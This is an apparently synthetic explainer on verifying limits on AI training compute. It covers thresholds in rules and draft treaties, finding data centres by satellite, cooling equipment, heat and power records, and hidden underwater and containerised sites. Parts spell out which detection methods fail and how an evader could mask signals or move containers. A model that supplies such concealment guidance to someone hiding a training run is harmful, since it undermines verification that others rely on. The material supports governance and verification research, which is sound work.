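# Verifying limits on AI training compute when the training is hidden, moved or spread out

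## What limits on training compute require inspectors to prove

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The largest models of 2024 took about 10^25 FLOP, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Some governments have written compute thresholds into their rules, which are amounts of training compute or sizes of computing facility above which a duty applies. Researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties that would forbid training above a threshold. Any such limit needs a verifier, who checks compliance, and has to hold against an evader, who tries to break it secretly.

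### Why the rules count operations

Better models come from more computation and from better algorithms. Algorithms can be copied for free, but chips have to be made, shipped, housed and supplied with electricity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base their case for verification on that difference. Their text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to halt work on AI far smarter than humans. They point out that AI chips are expensive and specialised, and that training at the frontier takes thousands of them.

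Few firms can make these chips. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the fast memory that sits beside them, and ASML alone builds the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that monitoring production is feasible only because of this concentration.

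Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. The MIRI drafters cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year, so the models trained at a fixed compute limit become more capable over time. They also concede that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

Some rules cover the computing cluster as well as the training run. A cluster is a set of AI chips connected so that they can work on one task. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure clusters in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their performance. One H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, which draws roughly 10 megawatts, could reach 10^26 FLOP in 116 days and 10^24 in a little over one day. Real runs take longer because chips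 spend part of their time waiting for data. A limit on total FLOP does not correspond to one cluster size, since a tenth of the chips can finish the same run in ten times the time.

### The thresholds on paper

The table compares three government rules with four proposed agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the figures for the proposals, which are the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025.

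| Rule | Training compute | Cluster | Effect | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^20 operations a second (about 100,000 H100s) | Companies report to the federal government | Repealed in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Developers notify the European Commission and must assess and reduce serious risks | Law |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | None | Developers publish safety documents and report serious incidents | State law |
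| MIRI draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Ban above 10^24; approval and monitoring from 10^22 | 16 H100-equivalents | No larger group of chips outside monitored sites | Proposed |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban above 10^25 | None | Prohibition | Proposed |
| Miotti and colleagues | Ban above 10^27; licence from 10^25 | Ban above 10^19 operations a second; licence from 10^17 | Prohibition and licensing | Proposed |
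| Aguirre | Ban above 10^27; licence from 10^25 | Ban above 10^20 operations a second; licence from 10^18 | Prohibition and licensing | Proposed |

The three government rules impose paperwork and safety duties on large training runs, but none of them prohibits training a model, however large. A regulator who suspects a breach can turn to an identifiable company. Only the proposals would ban runs above a certain size, and their compute limits differ by a factor of a thousand.

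MIRI's draft is the strictest. Two open models, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10^24, already slightly exceed its ban. Its cluster limit of 16 H100s equals two standard eight-chip servers, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in a week and reach the ban in about two years. An inspector enforcing MIRI's limit would have to account for equipment that fits in a cupboard, whereas one enforcing Aguirre's cluster ban would look for something the size of a large industrial plant.

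### No binding international limit exists

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement caps training compute. But after President Xi visited Washington in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a line for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover good practice in testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

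The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent described only one AI agreement, which keeps humans involved in major military decisions but does not limit AI development (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. President Trump told the assembled leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

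Calls to slow AI development have multiplied in the United States, but most would base limits on something other than compute. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, called for a slower pace in September and set out principles for a law on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He would rather block models that pass set levels of capability without matching gains in safety than cap computing power, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban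 on superintelligence and a pause on advanced development in the meantime. Their bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but Democrats have since won the midterm elections.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose regulating compute by its use. AI companies would disclose how they divide their chips between customers, safety work and research on stronger models, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the share for research on stronger models at 15% from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year.

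All of these schemes assume that the regulator already knows who the developer is. Perplexity and capability scores come from running the model, so a verifier without access to it can't use them. Heat, electricity use and chip shipments can sometimes be observed from outside. An agreement between rivals that limited capability would still need a way to establish that nobody was training a model in secret. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Amodei himself concedes that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable.

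### Three questions for the verifier

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever there is enough capacity to break an agreement, somebody must be monitoring it. They derive three problems from this principle.

1. Do known sites comply?
2. Do new chips reach known sites?
3. Does hidden capacity exist?

In practice, known sites are data centres that their owners have declared to the verifier. At these sites, the verifier can put inspectors and cameras in the building, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the work the operator claims to have done. If doubt remains, the operator can shut down the whole building from a single point. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work, with costs rising as the threshold falls and the rule covers more parties.

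The verifier tracks each new chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to its installation at a declared site. This is easier because there are few manufacturers, and in the worst case governments can halt production.

Hidden capacity means AI chips at undeclared sites, and the verifier has to show that there are none. If every new chip reaches a declared site, any hidden chips must have existed before the agreement began, so one thorough search at the start would in principle be enough. If chips leak out of the supply chain, the verifier has to keep searching for as long as the agreement lasts.

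Scher and colleagues say the search for older chips is still necessary, even though new chips will soon outnumber them. The danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, they argue, and a hidden cluster does not become weaker when the rest of the world buys more. They also don't think voluntary declarations would settle the matter between the two main parties, since each would assume that the other was hiding chips.

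Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as thresholds fall, the third question is the first that a verifier can no longer answer, and that without an answer the verifier monitors only what the parties choose to show. They assess only technical feasibility, setting aside legal and commercial obstacles that might limit verification sooner. They also leave out consumer graphics cards and do not examine how one state would check that another was enforcing the rules at home.

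### Companies, non-state groups and states

How hard it is to find hidden capacity depends a good deal on who is hiding it. A government that wants the limit to hold can use almost every method against a company, including demanding its accounts, asking the utility for its electricity records and sending in inspectors. If the government does not want to look, the company is in effect as hard to catch as a state evading the limit.

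A non-state group, criminal or ideological, publishes no accounts and may involve very few people. Money limits what it can do. At the 2025 price in the MIRI draft, about $31,000 a chip, 10,000 H100s cost over $300 million before buildings and electricity. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP therefore mostly concerns rich companies and states. A small business could afford the 16 chips at which the MIRI draft sets its limit, so inspectors enforcing it would have many more possible violators to consider.

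States are the hardest case because they control much of the evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a state can refuse overflights and that monitoring power use requires the cooperation of utilities, whereas satellites need nobody's consent. A state can also punish insiders who talk. Scher and colleagues name two threats, countries outside the agreement and covert state-backed projects in countries that have signed it. Countries outside the agreement have accepted no inspections, which leaves export controls, sanctions and intelligence. As of 2025, the MIRI drafters thought that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, and they cited the prospect of them as a reason to act early.

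### An early catalogue of methods

Wasil and colleagues drew up one of the first lists of methods a verifier could use. They assume an opponent who is trying to hide a forbidden training run or data centre, and they describe ten methods, with precedents from arms control, customs and financial policing. Five are national technical means, which a state can use without the other side's permission. For each method, the table gives their example of evasion and the question the method helps to answer in Koopmanschap and Barten's grouping.

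| Method | Signal | Example of evasion | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Buildings, cooling equipment and heat, seen from above | Underground site, concealed cooling | Hidden capacity |
| Whistleblowers | What insiders know | Secrecy measures, small organisation | Hidden capacity |
| Energy monitoring | Electricity consumption | Masked consumption, or a site inside a power plant | Hidden capacity |
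| Customs data | Movement of chips and parts across borders | Local manufacture, older chips | New chips |
| Financial intelligence | Large payments for AI hardware | Shell companies | New chips |

Three more methods are inspections of data centres, of chip factories and of AI developers. The last two use chips that report their location and chips that report forbidden uses. These five methods can reveal much more, but the inspections need the consent of the suspected state, and the chip methods need manufacturers to build in the reporting functions. Millions of chips without these functions are already in circulation.

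Most of the evasions in the table remove one signal and leave others. An underground data centre still consumes electricity, and a state that makes its own chips needs a factory, which is much harder to hide than a server room. Wasil and colleagues recommend combining methods in the hope that one will cover the gaps in another. Small sites are a harder problem because they give off less heat, have less unusual electricity bills and employ fewer people who might talk. Wasil and colleagues mention that compute could be spread over several small sites, but they do not work out how many of the catalogued methods would still work.

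"Verification methods for international AI agreements" tests none of the ten methods it describes. It calls its selection of methods unsystematic and leaves to later work an exercise in which one team tries to hide a training run and another tries to find it. The lack of testing shows in the entry on remote sensing, which says the heat of AI chips is difficult to mask but then lists concealed cooling as a way to mask it. Whether concealed cooling works depends on the size of the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten later tried to estimate, for each method, the facility size below which it stops working. Their figure for satellites rests on a single open analysis.

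## Finding large data centres by satellite, heat and power use

It is often possible to find a large data centre, and estimate how many chips it holds, without going inside. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, has done this for 96 AI data centres, most of them in the United States, and publishes the results. Companies are often secretive about these sites but rarely disguise the buildings, so the results show what outside observation can achieve when the owner isn't trying very hard to hide.

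### From a news report to a chip count

The search starts with candidate sites, which Epoch AI's staff collect from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media, according to its *Methodology*. Planning documents help, although they may not name the real owner. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, a post by a company that tracks such projects, gives the example of Meta operating as Wildcat LLC. Epoch's researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft data centres by accident while looking for one of Meta's buildings in an Ohio business park.

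If a report names only a city or county, they search satellite images of the area by eye. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building
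- rows of backup generators along its sides
- a substation, which connects it to the electricity grid

These features vary between countries. Chinese substations, for example, are often inside a building, with only the cables showing. Permits can provide details missing from the image. Backup diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, which lists their number and the power each supplies.

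Cooling equipment is the best guide to size. Almost all the electricity that a data centre uses ends up as heat, so the cooling plant has to be large enough to remove it. Epoch's researchers studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity rises with the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of each unit. They count the units in an image and calculate:

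IT power = capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computers themselves can draw. The overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. To get the power of the whole facility, the researchers multiply IT power by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. From these, the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow stated in a permit implies almost exactly the same figure. The building's IT power should therefore be between about 175 and 210 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry, updated in September 2026, lists 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents for the whole site, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate,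 the building would hold roughly 150,000 to 175,000 H100-equivalents.

The last step depends on the type of chip, which a picture of the roof can't show. Epoch's researchers usually infer it from who owns the site and when it opened, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. They then calculate:

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

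Newer chips do more work per watt, so this conversion goes out of date, and a site of a given size and heat output will be able to do much more training in two years than it can now. Epoch projects that IT power at Omaha will grow from 237 to 395 megawatts by late 2028, while computing capacity will grow from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents.

### How wrong the estimates can be

Based on manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be twice or half what Epoch's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The errors Epoch has found are smaller. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where its researchers learned the true capacity. Where they had some other reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value. But they had tuned the model partly on those reference values,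 which makes the close match weaker evidence of its accuracy. They expect an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

Misidentifying cooling equipment causes larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, so the model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

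Other evidence can narrow the range. For the data centre that Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, Epoch's estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147. Analysts can also estimate power from the floor area visible in an image. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) describes a machine-learning model that predicts power capacity from features such as floor area and climate, with an average error of about 8 megawatts. That is accurate enough for a 100-megawatt site but not for a 10-megawatt one.

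An error of a factor of two matters near a threshold, though it hardly matters when the question is whether a giant site exists. *A Narrow Path* proposes banning clusters above about 10,000 H100s, and a site that appears to be at that limit could hold 5,000 or 20,000. Satellite images are also unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, according to Scher and Thiergart (2025) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

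### What Epoch's 15% figure means

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that Epoch's inventory covered about 15% of the world's AI computing, a result other writers have reported in conflicting ways. At that time, the inventory held 13 large US sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million that customers worldwide had received. Those rounded numbers give a share nearer 17%.

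404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the figure correctly, as a share of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered. Koopmanschap and Barten instead apply it to a larger total of 20.2 million chips, which would mean the listed sites hold about 3 million.

Under either reading, 15% is the share Epoch had documented, not a detection rate. Epoch had covered some of the largest US sites and had not tried to find every data centre in the world. The other 85% includes sites that nobody was hiding and that Epoch had not yet studied. Epoch mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and it acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

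By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The listed sites ranged from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000. Staff had begun to look closely at China, and Epoch's *AI data centers* page lists a November report on Huawei's Horinger data centre. The inventory doesn't show what share of deliberately unreported sites a search would find, which a verifier would want to know.

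### Searching without a tip-off

Very large data centres are hard to miss during construction. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the Abilene project needs about two years, a few thousand construction workers and more land than 450 football pitches. But analysts still have to know where to look, and most of Epoch's candidate sites came from announcements and news reports.

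The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests commercial images on two sites whose locations were already public. It was written by a trained image analyst who had also worked on Epoch's inventory. For a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, it compares the developer's announcements with the construction visible in the images. The developer, Khazna, said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was at best nearing completion in August.

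The other site was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. The analyst could identify the substations, gas turbines and two kinds of cooling equipment. Epoch's estimates of its power ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300.

Despite these results, the Federation's study concludes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Even very large data centres may look too generic for an analyst to recognise without knowing where to look. The images work better for following construction, when a site changes month by month, than for watching a finished building. They also work better in sunny places, since clouds block the view.

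Software could search far more ground than a person, but the published tests don't yet show that it would succeed. Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bench CLS*, tested seven image-recognition models on 18,756 satellite images of infrastructure. They used free images in which each pixel covers 10 metres, too coarse to show individual fans. Data centres were among the easiest types to recognise, with an F1 score of 77.6%. (F1 combines the share of real data centres that the model recognises with the share of its identifications that are correct.)

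In this test, though, every image was centred on a known piece of infrastructure, and the model only had to choose among 13 types, such as airports, power plants and data centres. A search for hidden sites would also cover huge numbers of warehouses, factories and offices, which the test left out. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads.

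### How the signal fades below 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about large sites. They conclude that satellites reliably find undisguised facilities above about 10 megawatts, the power needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents. Such a facility fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs tall arrays of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant. Operators rarely find this equipment worth buying below 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones, so a large array beside a small building is suspicious.

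Standard designs for data centres of 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 megawatt, use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same equipment, so an analyst has little evidence that a building is a data centre. Smaller sites can fit into a shipping container and have no distinctive cooling.

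The evidence for a 10-megawatt detection limit comes from one source, a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range.

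Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites the sample contained or how often the classifier mistook an ordinary building for a data centre. Without those numbers, its perfect score on sites above 10 megawatts is weak evidence of how well it would do in a search of a whole country. They think the classifier shows that sites of that size can be detected, and that a determined search might find smaller ones.

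A search for cooling equipment could also miss some data centres above the limit, even if nobody had tried to hide them. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, according to Epoch AI, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips give off more heat in less space.

### Electricity records

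When a data centre buys electricity, the utility company records how much it uses. Most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night, while data centres draw a high and fairly steady load around the clock. A utility can pick out customers with this steady pattern, including those whose buildings look ordinary from above. Satellite images may also reveal sites that utility records miss.

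Many ordinary electricity customers also use power around the clock. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023, with 70% confidence, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. They thought this was probably an undercount, because they lacked data on Chinese facilities and on companies' private data centres. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of about 75 megawatts each. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses also run day and night.

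A government could plausibly check every customer of this size, since it would have at most a few thousand to visit. At 1 megawatt, there are between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, and hotels, cold stores and telephone exchanges could also be mistaken for them. Above 0.1 megawatts, Pilz and Heim counted 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of other US businesses use a similar amount of power.

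Electricity records are also useful at sites the verifier already knows about. Cooling equipment indicates roughly the most power a site could use, while the meter records what it does use. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity. If a declared site used much more power than its reported workload needed, inspectors would have a reason to ask questions.

### Infrared, aircraft and sensors on the ground

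Infrared satellites measure heat, which even a plain-looking building gives off. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for data centres that stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day because their chips never stop running. They judge the method highly feasible within a year, but this rating is not based on a test.

Low resolution has been a major obstacle to finding data centres by their heat. Each thermal pixel from the American Landsat-8 satellite covers 100 metres by 100 metres, about five times the area of a building for 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the building's heat blends into its surroundings. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects it to show useful detail on buildings and equipment, but leaves testing this to future research.

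Sharper images won't show why a building is warm. The blogger Masley, criticising a paper on data centres and land temperatures, argues that data centres look hot from space because they are buildings, whatever happens inside them. An analyst would need to compare a suspected data centre with similar buildings nearby, preferably both by day and at night.

Aircraft and drones get closer than satellites. They can resolve details of a few centimetres and photograph a building from the side, and Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to check whether a site is running. Aerial photographs of Colossus taken in March 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, while xAI's permits covered 15. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. The United States allows such flights, but a state with something to hide can close its airspace, and even permitted flights can show only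 the outside of a building.

Ground sensors can pick up noise, electromagnetic emissions, and vibrations from compressors and fans. They are most useful for underground sites, which cameras can't see. Scher and Thiergart note that governments already use such methods to detect underground construction. The sensors have to be close to the target, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion. Damping could also hide the vibrations. Intercepting internet traffic helps even less, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the data centre.

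### What concealment takes away

An evader willing to spend money can remove several of these signals. Putting a data centre underground hides the building and its cooling equipment. Disguising it as an ordinary industrial building removes the features that analysts look for. Generating electricity on site avoids a utility record. Koopmanschap and Barten consider on-site generation fairly easy at any scale, and note that US policy may make it look normal by encouraging data centres to supply their own power.

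Each of these measures leaves evidence. Gas turbines need fuel, and their exhaust stacks are visible from above, as they were in Memphis. Digging a cavern for thousands of servers produces a lot of rock. Heat is the hardest signal to remove, because the energy the servers use has to be released somewhere.

The most detailed study of a single hiding place, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), considers a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, housed in 75 to 100 sealed capsules. The cluster would draw 150 to 200 megawatts. Nobody has built an underwater data centre close to that size. Microsoft's best-known experiment, Project Natick, ran 864 servers on 240 kilowatts off the Scottish coast from 2018 to 2020.

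They first ask whether a satellite could detect the warmer water. The sea's surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5 degrees, even in relatively stable ocean basins, so the capsules would have to warm it by more than that. Suppose that 200 megawatts of heat enters a stream of water 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep. Warming a cubic metre of seawater by one degree takes about 4 million joules. The warming then stays below 0.3 degrees if the current is faster than

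200,000,000 ÷ (4,000,000 × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 metres per second.

Coastal currents are usually faster than this, so a thermal satellite would probably detect nothing. In calm water, such as a lake, a similar calculation gives a warming of about 0.7 to 2.4 degrees, which would stand out.

Sound travels further, and an underwater microphone could pick up the 100 or 120 hertz hum of the cluster's electrical transformers from roughly 5 to 20 kilometres away. Placing a microphone that close would usually mean entering the suspected state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the verifier would also need a sonar survey to identify the source.

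Teague and colleagues think a verifier would have the best chance of finding such a cluster while it is being built. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables it would need. Most carry transponders, and radar satellites can spot ships that have switched theirs off.

Ships would also return to the site for repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. To fix some of these failures, a person has to unplug and clean a connector. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but this would take considerable money and time.

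Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed is a much less likely hiding place than a mine or a disguised factory. On land, staff can repair the machines, and deliveries look like any other freight. A land site may be easier to find once it is running, but its construction attracts less attention. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect satellite and infrared images to work best when inspectors can visit suspect sites, and to work poorly against well-hidden sites with strong security.

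If a data centre on land was finished before the agreement began, analysts could still search commercial archives of old satellite images for excavation or foundations that nobody thought worth examining at the time. Old images are often easier to get than new ones.

No published test has tried these methods against someone actively hiding a large cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They say that there is little research on concealment and that intelligence agencies may be able to do more than public studies suggest. Their only upper bound comes from sales data, in which roughly a million chips have no known owner.

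Sites in this range are large enough to break most of the proposed limits. At full speed, 100,000 H100s would take under four months to reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest training limit in any of the four draft agreements.

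## Small and movable data centres in shipping containers

A containerised data centre is a shipping container or similar steel box that leaves the factory with servers, power equipment, cooling and networking already installed. Phone companies began building this way in the 1980s and 1990s to equip mobile masts, according to Uptime Institute's *Modular data centers look to solve the challenges of AI* (2026). Data centre builders adopted the idea in the 2000s, first with units of tens or hundreds of kilowatts and later with units of several megawatts. Satellite searches for data centres become unreliable somewhere below 10 megawatts, and a single container can draw a hundredth of that.

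### What fits in one container

Koopmanschap and Barten's smallest case is a 12-metre container that the equipment maker Vertiv was selling in 2018. It holds about 100 H100-equivalents, or roughly a dozen standard servers, and draws about 100 kilowatts. Two to six cooling units inside pass the heat to outdoor condensers, which look like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of US commercial buildings.

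At 100 H100-equivalents per container, 10,000 H100-equivalents would fill 100 containers. One container performs about 10^17 operations a second, the speed at which *A Narrow Path* would require a licence. Running continuously, it would reach the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 116 days.

Newer designs fit much more computing power into a container than the 2018 one did. Vertiv's newer modular line supports more than 100 kilowatts in a single rack, according to Converge Digest, which is as much as the whole 2018 container drew. UC Davis' *Modular, Agile and Sustainable AI Datacenters* describes a design that puts up to 1.5 megawatts of computers into two joined 6-metre containers. At about a kilowatt per H100, that is 1,500 chips, and seven such pairs would be enough for 10,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the work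 chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so a 100-kilowatt container could hold the equivalent of 400 H100s after three years.

Packing chips more densely reduces the number of containers but not the heat. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts however they are housed, and a 1.5-megawatt pair needs far more cooling equipment outside than the older container did. An evader who parked 100 containers in one yard would create the kind of site that satellites find most easily. To avoid this, the evader would have to spread the containers across many separate addresses.

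### Units on sale in 2025 and 2026

Companies now sell containerised AI data centres in a wide range of sizes. Armada says customers can set up its megawatt-scale unit, Leviathan, in weeks, even in remote places (Plautz 2025, *These data centers can ‘plug and play’ into power plants*). The firm's larger product, Orion, has six modules, 2,880 AI chips and a capacity of 10 megawatts (w.media, *Armada targets sovereign AI with 10 MW Orion debut*). DUG puts its Nomad system into standard shipping containers, with the servers immersed in cooling fluid (StorageReview).

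Duos Edge AI and the Korean firm LG CNS offer units that hold up to 576 Nvidia chips each, according to a daily.dev summary of an *IEEE Spectrum* article. Duos has agreed to supply 2,304 chips to one customer, enough to fill four units. LG plans a campus of 50 units in Busan, with more than 28,000 chips.

Some of the newest units are too tall to pass for ordinary freight. The Japanese firm Getworks sells containers more than 4 metres high, because AI servers and their liquid cooling no longer fit in a standard one (PR Times' *Getworks Launches Custom-Spec Container Data Centers for AI GPU Servers* (2026)). On a trailer, a container that tall would exceed the US highway height limit of 13.5 feet, or 4.1 metres (Introl's *Modular Data Center Design for Rapid AI Deployment*).

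Most of these products travel from the factory to a site and then stay there. LG's campus is a large data centre delivered in pieces, and it would be about as visible as any other data centre of its size.

### Small size and movement are separate problems

A small data centre is harder to spot from above, and its electricity use can pass for that of an ordinary business. Once somebody has found the address, though, small size no longer protects the evader, because an inspector who arrives a month later will still find the chips there.

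A satellite image or an insider's tip about a data centre in a shipping container is useful only until the container is moved, and inspectors who announce a visit a month ahead may find an empty yard. This is also true of large units that are easy to see by satellite.

How much notice inspectors can give depends on how quickly the operator can pack up. Duos trucks its units to sites in Corpus Christi, Texas, and switches them on "within days rather than months", according to Data Centre Magazine in August 2026. If leaving takes about as long as arriving, the operator could clear out with a month's notice but not with a day's. Verifiers would therefore need challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site at short notice at the request of another party. The chance that such a visit succeeds depends on the terms of access as well as on speed.

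### What each move costs

A move interrupts the computing and requires the operator to arrange a new site. Most of these arrangements leave a record with somebody else.

| Cost | What the operator needs | Records it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime | Time to pack, move, reconnect and test | Electricity use that stops at one address and starts at another |
| Power | A grid connection of 100 kilowatts or more, or a generator | Utility applications and meter readings, or fuel deliveries |
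| Cooling | Space for outdoor equipment, and protection from dust and damp | Equipment orders, and warm equipment in the open |
| Transport | A lorry and lifting gear | Haulage invoices, toll and weighbridge data, permits for oversized loads |
| Network access | A fibre or satellite connection | Contracts and traffic data held by the provider |
| Staff | Drivers, electricians, technicians and a willing landowner | Payroll and travel records, and people who might talk |

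If each move takes three days, a container that moves once a month loses 10% of its computing time, and one that moves every week loses more than 40%. At one move a month, 100 containers would need about 129 days instead of 116 to reach 10^26 FLOP, even if linking them into one run caused no slowdown. They would also make roughly 400 lorry journeys in that time.

Suppliers already design for some of these needs. Data Center Frontier's *Duos Pairs Mobile Power and Modular Edge Data Centers* describes a patented entrance with two doors and an air filter, which keeps out dust and moisture at rough sites. Generators can replace a grid connection but have to be refuelled. A diesel generator gets roughly 4 kilowatt-hours from a litre, so a 100-kilowatt container would burn about 600 litres a day, not counting fuel for cooling. A hundred containers would need about 60,000 litres, or two road tankers,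 a day.

Repairs require more visits. At the failure rate per chip that Teague and colleagues give for Meta's Llama 3 run, one container would have a failure about every three weeks. A hundred containers, at up to 100 addresses, would together have almost five failures a day. Some failures need no visit, but technicians would still see many of the sites.

The closest real cases of computing that moves to avoid notice are illegal cryptocurrency mines in Russia. In Buryatia, three people put about 100 mining machines in the back of a truck, drove along power lines and connected to the grid illegally, according to a report on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Police detained them and two helpers. ForkLog's *Mining farm found in an old truck in the Novosibirsk region* describes how grid company employees found a truck that could move between transformer substations. Both groups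 were stealing electricity, and an evader who paid for it would avoid the risk of being caught for theft. These cases also don't show how many such trucks have gone undetected.

### Which methods lose value and which gain

Satellites, aircraft and electricity records are far less useful for detecting a data centre in a single container. Lists of declared sites also become less useful if owners can move equipment without telling the verifier.

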